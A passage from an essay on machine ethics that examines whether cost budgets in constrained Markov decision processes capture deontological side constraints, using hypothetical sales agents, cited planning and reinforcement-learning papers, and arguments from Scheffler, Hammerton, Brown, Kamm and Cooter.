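Scheffler was troubled by the paradox of deontology, the puzzle of why someone should refuse to commit one violation that would prevent several. Chappell (2005), in the blog post *Moral Goals vs. Side-Constraints*, sides with the critics of constraints. On this view, a murder matters because somebody died, and the moral status of the killer's act adds nothing to the loss.

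Chappell also uses Parfit's argument that agent-relative moralities can defeat themselves. Suppose two sales agents are each about to break three promises, and each has time to save either one of its own promises or two of the other's. If each saves its own, each breaks two promises, but if each helps the other, each breaks only one. So agents that try to minimize only their own violations can end up committing more of them.

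A deontologist can answer that a constraint doesn't set an aim. Lippert-Rasmussen (1999), in *In What Way are Constraints Paradoxical?*, holds that constraints forbid people to harm the innocent, which is different from requiring them to harm as few innocents as possible. He supports this with the time-relativity of constraints, citing Frances Kamm's 1989 work. A constraint forbids a person to harm one innocent even to reduce the number she herself will harm, and someone aiming at a low total would ignore that prohibition. He concludes that defenders of constraints need no view about which states of affairs are valuable, so they are not irrationally turning down an outcome their own theory ranks higher.

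This defence doesn't work for an agent with a budget, because a budget does limit a total. If the two sales agents each had a budget of 1, both would exceed it if each looked after its own promises, but neither would if they helped each other.

Kamm also drew on time-relativity to explain why constraints exist. If they existed to minimize an agent's own violations, a person who was going to kill five people later could kill one now to reduce the number she kills. If that is still wrong, the explanation probably lies with the victim. Kamm holds that people are inviolable, and that they would have a lower moral status if it were permissible to harm them in this way. Lippert-Rasmussen questions arguments that people are inviolable because it would be good if they were. He also points out that if inviolability depends on having a rational will, one-year-old children might not have it.

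Schuessler denies that a person's present and future wrongs can conflict in this way. An accountable person can always refrain from torturing later, so she never needs to torture someone now to stop herself. If she is going to be psychotic or under someone else's control by then, she won't be morally accountable for the later acts.

Something similar holds in a CMDP, where a policy covers every step. If a harmless action will be available at step 10, the agent can plan to take it and doesn't need to do wrong now to restrain itself later. Schuessler's point helps with killing and torture but not with the deliveries, because once the agent has used the stock, nothing it can do at step 10 will keep the other three promises.

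Hammerton (2020), in *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*, bases an argument on conflicts like this one. He compares several rules that all forbid a person to break a promise in order to prevent others from breaking theirs. Three of these rules correspond to ways of using a cost on the agent's own broken promises.

| Rule | Counterpart for a learning agent | Verdict on the deliveries |
|---|---|---|
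| Never break a promise | A budget of zero | Both options are wrong |
| Minimise your own promise-breaking | Lowest expected total cost first, then reward | Break today's promise |
| Minimise your promise-breaking at each moment | Lowest cost of the current action first, then reward | Keep today's promise |

Hammerton objects that the absolute rule gives no guidance when promises conflict, not even against breaking all four. He reports a reply by Johnson, who accepts that in some conflicts every option is wrong but says the agent still ought to choose the one with the fewest breaches. This separates what is right from what one ought to do, which Hammerton says Johnson herself concedes is counterintuitive.

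Another response is to deny that numbers count and toss a coin, which gives every customer an equal chance of having their promise kept. In the delivery case, a coin toss has an expected cost of 2, which is within a budget of 2. Hammerton rejects this response because most people think that, other things being equal, it is better to break one promise than three.

### Can any moral theory become a ranking of outcomes?

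Consequentializing a moral theory means rewriting it as a rule to bring about the best outcome under some ranking. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* lists James Dreier, Martin Peterson and Douglas Portmore among the philosophers who think this is possible for every plausible moral theory. The earlier result that the best policy within a budget also maximises a weighted sum is a similar idea in mathematics.

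The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who could break a promise to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Two broken promises are worse than one, so Abe should break his if outcomes are ranked by overall goodness. Consequentializers usually respond by giving each person a separate ranking. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so his ranking can place the outcome in which he keeps his word above the one in which Bert and Carl keep theirs. If he maximises according to that ranking, he keeps his promise, as a side constraint would require.

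In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) argues that this strategy has limits. He defines consequentialism as the view that an act is right exactly when its outcome is at the top of a single complete ranking of possible worlds. He proves that a theory has this form only if it meets three conditions.

*Agent neutrality* means that people who choose from the same set of worlds get the same verdict. Side constraints fail this condition. Given a world in which only Abe violates a right and another in which only Bert does, each must choose the world in which the other does. Emet similarly argues in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* that no ranking that applies to everyone can forbid each of two people from killing one person to stop the other from killing two.

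*No moral dilemmas* means that at least one available option is always right. A theory with several absolute prohibitions fails if they can conflict.

*Dominance* means that if one option is right and another is wrong in some situation, the wrong one can't be right in any other situation where both are available. Brown's counterexample is a theory on which an outcome is right if it has at least 80% of the well-being of the best available one, and wrong otherwise. If the options have 80, 100 and 120 units of well-being, the one with 80 is wrong and the one with 100 is right, but if they have 60, 80 and 100, both are right.

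If we apply Brown's definition to policies instead of worlds, a single-agent CMDP fits it well. The agent chooses the highest-reward policy within the budget, which is equivalent to ranking policies by reward and putting all infeasible ones at the bottom. The exception is when no policy is feasible, because the CMDP then has no solution, whereas a maximiser with finitely many options always has a best one. An absolutist theory can similarly classify every option as wrong.

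Defenders of consequentializing have answers to Brown. Dreier says theories with such dilemmas are implausible anyway. Peterson suggests a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C, and C above A, so that each option ranks below another. Brown's definition excludes this because it requires transitive rankings.

Brown anticipated the proposal to give each person a separate ranking, and he represents it as a ranking of world-person pairs. But nobody has to choose between being Abe in one world and being Bert in another, so many rankings of the pairs fit the same verdicts. There is then no single good for everyone to maximise. This is a serious objection if consequentialism requires a shared good, but it doesn't stop a designer from giving each agent its own cost function.

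Some philosophers think a constraint may not need agent-relative rules or rankings. Dougherty's *Agent-neutral deontology* (2011) defends versions of deontology that do without them. Hammerton reports one agent-neutral rule, which tells everyone to ensure that nobody breaks a promise in order to prevent others from breaking more, but he adds that philosophers dispute whether it captures the constraint. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* proposes "de se consequentialism", which assesses outcomes in first-person terms, so the relevant fact is "I lie" and not "Abe lies". A cost on actions also has this first-person form. If designers copy one cost function into a thousand sales agents, each agent will count only its own lies.

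Even if the verdicts match, the rewritten theory may lose the explanation for them. Schuessler compares such a theory to Ptolemaic astronomy, which for a long time gave the same positions for the stars as the sun-centred theory but explained less. Time-relativity makes this problem harder for consequentializers. Abe is as responsible for the promises he will break next week as for the one he might break today, so his special responsibility doesn't explain why today's promise should come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether consequentializers can explain why it is sometimes wrong to violate a constraint even when doing so would minimise one's own violations.

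People who want a usable model may not need the explanation. Seth Lazar consequentializes his own deontological theory so that he can apply decision theory to it when the facts are uncertain. Designers of learning agents can also do without the explanation, but they still need the verdicts to match, and the budget leads to a different verdict on the deliveries.

### A limit on the current action

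To match a time-relative constraint, the designers would have to make costs depend on both the agent and the moment of choice. Whenever the agent chooses, a breach at that step has to outweigh any number of later ones. A CMDP can't do this with a discount factor, because it adds up costs over the whole run with weights fixed at the start.

The two indices are independent. In an example Hammerton takes from John Broome, everyone must do as much as possible for miners who are trapped now, even if more miners will go unsaved in the future. That rule depends on the moment of choice but is the same for everyone.

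Even when each step has its own limit and there is no total to minimise, an agent may have to break a promise now to reduce a later cost. Suppose the expected cost of each step may be at most 1. Breaking today's promise incurs a cost of 1 today and none later, so it meets every limit. Keeping it incurs a cost of 3 at step 10, which exceeds the limit. The agent therefore has to break today's promise at least two-thirds of the time. Because a single policy must meet all the limits, the limit for step 10 affects what the agent does today.

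Each limit should instead restrict only the choice at its own step. The designers can achieve this by removing actions. In state $s$, agent $i$ may choose only from the set

$$A_i(s) = \{\,a : c_i(s,a) = \min_{a'} c_i(s,a')\,\},$$

where $c_i$ counts only the violations that agent $i$ commits by taking that action. The agent then maximises reward using the actions that remain. It keeps today's promise because that action costs 0 and breaking the promise costs 1. At step 10 it breaks the other three, because it has no way to keep them.

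Whenever a harmless action is available, this rule works like one of Nozick's side constraints. It needs no budget, no discounting of costs and no randomising. It also rules out fewer actions than a zero budget on the whole run, because a zero budget also forbids harmless acts that make a later violation unavoidable.

But a limit on the current action alone doesn't require the agent to prevent its own later violations. Hammerton points out that a person does wrong if she could easily act today to avoid breaking a promise tomorrow and doesn't, yet she hasn't violated a rule that covers only the present moment. A sales agent under such a rule could promise the same box to ten customers, because making the promises doesn't itself break any of them.

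The designers could add a second priority, so that the agent chooses among the permitted actions by first minimising its expected future violations and then maximising reward. It would order stock early and stop making promises it couldn't keep, but it still wouldn't break today's promise in order to keep the other three. A budget for future violations would be less demanding, but the agent would have to be allowed to exceed it in cases like the deliveries, where keeping today's promise makes three later breaches unavoidable.

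If $c_i$ is the expected number of violations, the rule is also as strict about small risks as a lexicographic ordering. Designers could permit every action with a risk below some limit, but the risks would add up if the agent took one at every step.

The hardest problem is deciding which act a violation belongs to. Hammerton imagines someone who sets up a computer program to take money from another person's account and can't deactivate it. He finds it plausible that the wrong occurs when the person sets up the program, not when the money moves. If the designers assigned the cost to the transfer, the rule would allow an agent to start the program, so they have to assign it to the earlier act. But keeping today's promise also leads to violations that the agent can't prevent later. If the designers assigned the three breaches at step 10 to today's delivery, keeping the promise would have a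 cost of 3 and breaking it a cost of 1, so the agent would break it.

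## Which moral theories does a cost budget fit?

A budget on total violations can require the sales agent to break today's promise. A time-relative constraint forbids this, so the budget fits that part of deontology poorly. It could still fit another moral theory, and machine ethicists, who study how to make machines behave ethically, have already written several theories as constraints on a Markov decision process.

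### Ethical theories as constraints on a policy

In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) separate an agent's task from its ethics. An ordinary Markov decision process describes the task. A "moral principle" classifies every policy as moral or immoral, and the agent follows the moral policy with the highest reward. They reject the simpler approach of adding ethics to the reward, because a small change in the reward can change behaviour a great deal, and because a single number would have to combine things with no common measure.

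Their first principle is a version of divine command theory, on which an act is right or wrong because a divine being commands or forbids it. The designers list a set $F$ of forbidden states, and the policy may never take an action that has any chance of leading to one:

$$P(f \mid s, \pi(s)) = 0 \qquad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every } f \in F$$

This is an almost-sure constraint, and a budget of zero would have the same effect. The formula doesn't refer to God, so any absolutist theory that can list the states it forbids would take the same form.

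Their second principle is a version of W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties. Ross thought that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and helping others, which can conflict. In the formal version, neglecting duty $\delta$ in state $s$ incurs a penalty $\phi(\delta,s)$, and the expected total penalty must stay within a tolerance $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\;\sum_{\delta \in \Delta(s_t)} \phi(\delta, s_t)\right] \le \tau$$

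Here $\Delta(s)$ is the set of duties the agent neglects in state $s$. This is a CMDP in which the penalties are the costs and the tolerance is the budget.

A third principle, for virtue ethics, allows an action only if a moral exemplar took it in the same state in a recorded demonstration.

Svegliato and colleagues tested all three on a simulated car driving across a city. On each road, the car met light pedestrian traffic 80% of the time and heavy traffic otherwise. It then drove at the speed limit, 10 miles per hour below it or 10 above it. Speeding was a forbidden state, and in a stricter version so was driving at the limit in heavy traffic. The car also had two duties. It neglected the duty of careful operation by doing either of those things, and the duty of smooth operation by driving slowly in light traffic.

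The researchers measured a "price of morality", the largest loss that the ethical constraint could cause the car in any state. The reward depended on journey time, and the table gives this loss as a percentage of what the best unconstrained policy achieved.

| Principle | Setting | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | Speeding | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| | Speeding, or normal speed in heavy traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
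| Duties | Tolerance of 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| | Tolerance of 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| | Tolerance of 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Virtue | Cautious exemplars | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| | Exemplars who also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

The car with cautious exemplars (virtue ethics) has exactly the same figures as the car with the longer list of forbidden states (divine command theory), so two theories that explain morality very differently led to the same driving here. A constraint can reproduce a theory's verdicts on a task without containing any of the theory's reasons for them.

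The duties version does not reproduce Ross's verdicts. For Ross, a duty gives way to a weightier duty, as when someone misses an appointment to help the victim of an accident. With a tolerance of 9, the car sometimes sped along its first road in light traffic, and it drove at the normal speed there in heavy traffic. No other duty required this. The car would have fulfilled both duties everywhere by driving at the limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic. It neglected its duty of care in order to arrive sooner, because it was rewarded for speed and the tolerance permitted some neglect.

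Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program a car to meet a requirement. At most once per trip, on average, the car could speed in light traffic or drive at the normal speed in heavy traffic, but it could never speed in heavy traffic. Each expert tried to enforce this once by changing the reward and once by specifying duties, penalties and a tolerance. Most of the reward-based cars were either too slow or committed too many violations. All the cars with duties met the requirement, each with exactly one violation, the most allowed. Programming them took the experts 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 for the reward-based cars.

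A tolerance can't fully express the "never" in that requirement. If speeding in heavy traffic has a penalty of 100 and the tolerance is 1, the car could still speed on one trip in a hundred. The experts' cars never did, presumably because speeding saved too little time to justify so large a penalty.

The same framework can also encode moral theories that are not based on prohibitions. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021) adds principles based on the Golden Rule, act utilitarianism and John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose without knowing their own circumstances. Under the utilitarian principle, a car merging into a single lane might have to minimise the total driving time of everyone on the road. An agent that maximises a reward subject to a moral constraint is therefore not necessarily deontological, since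 the constraint can be utilitarian.

### Obligations derived from the best action

Deontic logic studies statements about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses it to replace the numerical cost with a formula. A formula might require an agent to ensure at least a 0.5 probability of reaching a goal without falling into a pit. For the sales agent, it could require a probability of at least 0.95 of getting through the day without lying, which is a chance constraint, or a probability of 1, which is a prohibition.

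Makarova and Abbas admit that such thresholds can look arbitrary, since 0.51 would seem as good as 0.5. They reply that engineers often derive the thresholds from the failure rates of a system's components and from a wider argument about what is acceptable in the system's intended use. That works for a robot whose wheels may slip, but it is harder to see what failure rate would justify a 5% chance of deliberate lying.

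Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the formula. In each state, it rules out actions that would make the probability of satisfying the formula too low, then switches to the remaining action with the highest expected reward if that improves the policy. It stops when no single switch helps, so it can miss a better policy that requires several changes at once. It found the best policy in a problem with four states. In one with six states, it stopped at a worse policy, so the researchers made it choose some actions at random to help it find a better one. In another test, a robot needed at least a 0.85 probability of reaching its goal without entering a hazard. Even with the best amount of randomness, the algorithm found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs.

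The philosophical difficulty comes from how the logic defines an obligation. An agent ought to bring about an outcome if that outcome holds whenever the agent acts optimally, and the optimal action is the one with the highest expected value. So there are two rewards, one for the task and one for ethics. An agent that meets its obligations picks the policy with the highest task reward among those that maximise the ethical reward, which is a lexicographic ordering with ethics first.

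The ethical reward determines whether such obligations include side constraints. In the earlier example, a colleague is about to lie to three customers, and the agent can stop the colleague by lying to a fourth. If the ethical reward falls by 1 for every lie that anyone tells, the agent's best action is to lie, and the logic implies that it ought to lie. By Scheffler's definition, this agent has no side constraint against lying.

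If the designers chose an ethical reward that counts only the lie the agent would tell now, the logic would imply that the agent ought not to lie. But the reward could hardly explain why lying is forbidden, because they would have chosen it on the belief that lying is forbidden. Makarova and Abbas notice a similar circularity. If the ethical reward can't be a simple sum over steps, someone needs a logical rule to determine which courses of events are best, but the logic was supposed to derive obligations from what is best.

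In practice, their algorithm works directly from the formula and never uses the ethical reward, so a designer can enforce a prohibition without believing that obligations come from expected value.

### Reasons that outrank one another

In her master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) argues that existing methods commit designers to a disputed family of moral theories, consequentialism if they use rewards and deontology if they use rules. Her main example is a robot that must carry a package over a narrow bridge. The robot might collide with someone and push them off the bridge, and anyone who falls into the river will drown unless the robot rescues them.

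Dargasz shows how to write this as a CMDP. One cost function assigns 1 if the robot pushes someone into the water, and another assigns 1 if someone drowns. If both limits are zero, the constraints may rule out every action when the robot can reach a drowning person only by getting past someone on the bridge. She suggests that designers could give priority to avoiding direct harm by setting the limit for pushing to 0 and the limit for drowning to 1. But if only one person falls in per run, the robot stays within the drowning limit even if it delivers its package and lets that person drown.

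Dargasz doubts that a duty to rescue is a constraint at all. It seems more like a second task, for which the robot has to interrupt its delivery. If people in the river can't get out on their own but are in no danger of drowning, the robot ought to help them eventually, but it hasn't definitely failed to at any particular moment, because it could still help later. Safe reinforcement learning enforces requirements whose violation can be detected at a definite point, so she concludes that safe reinforcement learning alone cannot enforce this duty.

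Dargasz's alternative is an agent that learns reasons. Each reason is a rule linking a fact to an obligation, such as "someone is in the water, so rescue them". A human or another judge corrects the agent case by case, and from these corrections it learns new rules and which rules take priority. A filter removes actions that would break a prohibition, and a separately trained network carries out rescues. The agent may learn to put rescue above the rule against pushing, which Dargasz considers arguably sound. Nozick would disagree, since such an agent would push one person into the river to save another.

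This design is closer to Ross's theory than a tolerance on expected penalties is, because only another duty can override a duty, and delivering the package never can. In Dargasz's tests, the agent took the shortest route to a drowning person even when it could have delivered the package on the way by taking a slightly longer one.

Ignoring probabilities can lead to avoidable harm, however. In one simulated dilemma, an agent trained on weighted rewards rescued everyone without pushing anyone off the bridge. The reason-based agent also rescued everyone but consistently pushed the person on the bridge into the water on its way. Dargasz replies that the first agent had learned peculiarities of that simulation that would not hold elsewhere. Even if so, the push was unnecessary in that simulation, and an agent that could estimate how long the swimmer would last might have recognized this.

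How an agent treats its assigned task also matters. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) compares agents that may depart from a user's instructions for moral reasons. Two types combine deontic constraints with utilitarian reasoning, but only one of them also tries to preserve its commitment to the task. The two behaved very differently.

### Three sales agents

We can test which theory a budget fits by changing the stakes and seeing which agents act differently. Suppose three agents sell to the same customers. The first is an absolutist and never lies. The second is a threshold deontologist and lies only when the gain exceeds 5. The third has a budget of 0.05 lies per customer. The table shows how many lies each tells per 100 customers.

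| Situation | Absolutist | Threshold of 5 | Budget of 0.05 | Budget's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gains (A 10, B 4, C 1) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Every gain 100 times smaller | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.04 |
| Type A gain rises to 1,000 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Type C gain rises to 6 | 0 | 90 | 5 | 6 |
| Every gain 100 times larger | 0 | 100 | 5 | 400 |

If every gain shrinks a hundredfold, the threshold deontologist stops lying because no gain is large enough to justify it. The budget holder behaves exactly as before, so if one unit of gain is a dollar, it now deceives type B customers for a gain of four cents each.

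When the type A gain rises to 1,000, the budget holder's conduct doesn't change either, because it was already lying to every type A customer. It looks a little like the absolutist in not responding to the higher stakes, but the absolutist refuses every lie.

The budget holder does act on a threshold, its multiplier. In the fourth row, the multiplier rises to 6, and the agent moves three of its lies from type B customers to type C. The threshold deontologist chooses 5 based on a view about how bad lying is, and someone could argue that it should be 50. The multiplier instead depends on how many customers the agent has and how much it can gain from deceiving them, so the same lie can be acceptable in a poor market and unacceptable in a rich one.

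The comparison favors the budget, because real threshold deontologists rarely think profit can justify a wrong, and their thresholds usually concern harm to other people. Suppose that for 10 customers in every 100, a lie would save the customer's life, and that the designers have given saving a life an enormous reward. The absolutist still tells no lies. A threshold deontologist who thinks saving one life is enough to justify a lie would lie to all ten. The budget holder lies to five and lets the other five die. A budget can therefore be too strict when the stakes are very high, as well as too lenient when they are very low.

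A cost budget might more closely match what Kant called an imperfect duty, such as the duty to help others, which leaves people some choice about when and how to fulfil it. A person who ought to give a certain amount to charity each year may choose the recipients and skip some months, and a budget leaves the same kind of choice. But Kant did not think the duty to be truthful left people this choice.

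### Risks that everyone imposes

Budgets make much better moral sense for accidents and pollution. Even careful drivers sometimes hit people, so a zero limit on injuries would forbid driving. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars injures one person per million trips even when driven as carefully as possible. A society that wants the trips has to accept some rate of injury and decide how high it should be.

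For pollution, a limit on the total is often right. If the harm from a gas depends on how much of it is in the air, it makes little difference which factory emitted a given tonne, or on which day. A firm with an emissions budget will keep the emissions most expensive to avoid and cut the rest. The sales agent does the same when it lies only to the customers most profitable to deceive. With pollution, this selectivity is the reason for having a budget, because it achieves a given reduction at the lowest cost.

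Lies differ from driving risks in at least two ways. First, telling one customer the truth doesn't reduce another customer's loss from being lied to. Second, the sales agent chooses a victim each time it lies, whereas a careful driver never decides to hit a pedestrian. If he did, nobody would excuse him because his average risk was low. The agent's 5% is also an average, and a customer it chooses to lie to is certain to be deceived.

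Philosophers who believe in rights have long found risk difficult. Nozick asked how small a chance of harming someone has to be before imposing it no longer violates that person's rights. If the answer is zero, nearly everything is forbidden, and any higher threshold needs a reason why that much risk is acceptable.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes Sven-Ove Hansson's procedure, hypothetical retrospection, in which people imagine looking back on a decision from each way it might turn out and judge it by what they knew when they made it. In the paper's example, a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If the research fails, the company has nothing to regret, because it took a reasonable risk. If it makes the beauty product, it will regret missing the chance to save lives.

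Kolker and colleagues turned this into an algorithm that picks the action with the lowest probability of regret. An outcome of the chosen action counts as regret if it violates a moral theory that an outcome of some other action would not have violated, and if the chosen action was also more likely than the other action to violate that theory.

When the algorithm is applied to driving, its recommendation depends on which moral theories the designers include. If they include only a duty not to injure anyone, the algorithm recommends staying at home, because a driver who hits someone will always have reason to regret not having done so. If they add a theory that counts the benefits of travel and rank it equally, driving becomes the better choice, because staying at home is certain to cause regret, while driving causes it only in the rare event of a crash.

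The sales agent's lies also do badly on the same test. The agent could have been honest, which would have been less likely to deceive the customer, so every lie gives cause for regret, and no moral theory is likely to accept the firm's profit as sufficient justification. An accidental false statement by an agent that was already as careful as it could be gives no cause for regret, since no other action would have been less risky. A budget that counts either kind of falsehood as 1 does not distinguish between them.

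Kolker and colleagues also consider only policies that never randomise, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. They note that Svegliato and colleagues' approach may find no moral policy, whereas their own always finds the best one available.

In the main case study, the permitted action depends on whose risk the limit covers. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and can steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. If he waits two hours for a delivery, he has a 16% chance of surviving. If he steals at once, there is a 60% chance that both survive, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. Expected deaths are 0.84 if he waits and 0.5 if he steals. A limit of 0.5 on expected deaths would require him to steal, while a zero limit on his chance of killing Carla would require him to wait.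 A deontologist is likely to care that stealing would move part of the danger from Hal to someone who has not agreed to it, which a limit on expected deaths does not take into account.

Even for accidents, a budget may permit unnecessary risks. A car that gets more reward for arriving sooner will drive faster until its expected accidents reach the limit. The designers could prevent this by removing reckless manoeuvres from the car's available actions and applying the budget only to the accidents that remain. Similarly, they could ban deliberate lies by the sales agent and set a budget for its honest mistakes.

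### Prices and sanctions

Lawyers tend to see law as a set of commands backed by threats, while economists tend to see it as a set of official prices for behaviour that harms others. Cooter (1984) tried to connect the two views in *Prices and Sanctions*. According to a summary of his argument in the May/June 1985 issue of *Regulation*, a journal of the American Enterprise Institute, a sanction is a penalty for doing what is forbidden, while a price is what people pay to do something permitted. On this account, the economists' view is incomplete because "not all misbehavior ought to be available for purchase by willing buyers".

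Sanctions and prices also affect behaviour differently. A sanction divides conduct into permitted and forbidden zones, and the penalty jumps at the boundary. Most people stay well within the permitted zone, so a slightly larger fine changes little, but moving the boundary changes a lot. With a price, the amount paid rises gradually as someone does more, and small changes in the price affect what many people do.

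A cost budget works like a sanction on the agent's policy as a whole, since no gain justifies a rate above five lies per 100 customers, and the agent changes its behavior when the designers change the limit. Within that limit, the budget works like a price on each lie. Lying to a type A customer uses up a lie that would have gained 4 with a type B customer, so the agent lies to the type A customer whenever it gains more than 4. A side constraint would prohibit each lie, whatever the gain.

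Cooter also suggested a way to tell prices from sanctions in unclear cases. A price usually depends on how much harm a person does, not on their state of mind. A sanction usually depends on whether they acted deliberately, and it need not vary with the harm. Strict liability, where people pay for damage however careful they were, is a price, while liability for negligence is a sanction. By this test, a cost of 1 for every false statement or every collision is a price, whatever limit the designers put on the total.

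Cooter advises lawmakers to use a sanction when they know the right amount of an activity but can't measure the harm in each case, and to set a price when they can measure the harm but don't know the right amount. The same advice is useful to designers. A designer who knows what accident rate is acceptable, but can't say how much delay is worth accepting to prevent an injury, has good reason to set a limit and let training find the multiplier. One who can measure the harm of each tonne of pollution might do better with a fixed weight. A designer who thinks it is wrong to deceive customers for money also has reason to set a limit, because they already know that the right amount of deception is zero.

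A finite penalty works like a fixed weight on cost, so a large enough gain will outweigh it, though economists might answer that a large enough price is as good as a prohibition. Cooter's *Expressive Law and Economics* describes people who adopt a norm as their own and so attach a psychological penalty to breaking it, but that penalty can also be outweighed if it is finite. Migotti's *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost* grants that some penalties can easily be made to look just like prices, but rejects the argument that both exist essentially to attach costs to actions. If Migotti is right, someone who pays a fine for lying has still done something forbidden, whereas a sales agent's designers have not ruled out lies that stay within its budget.
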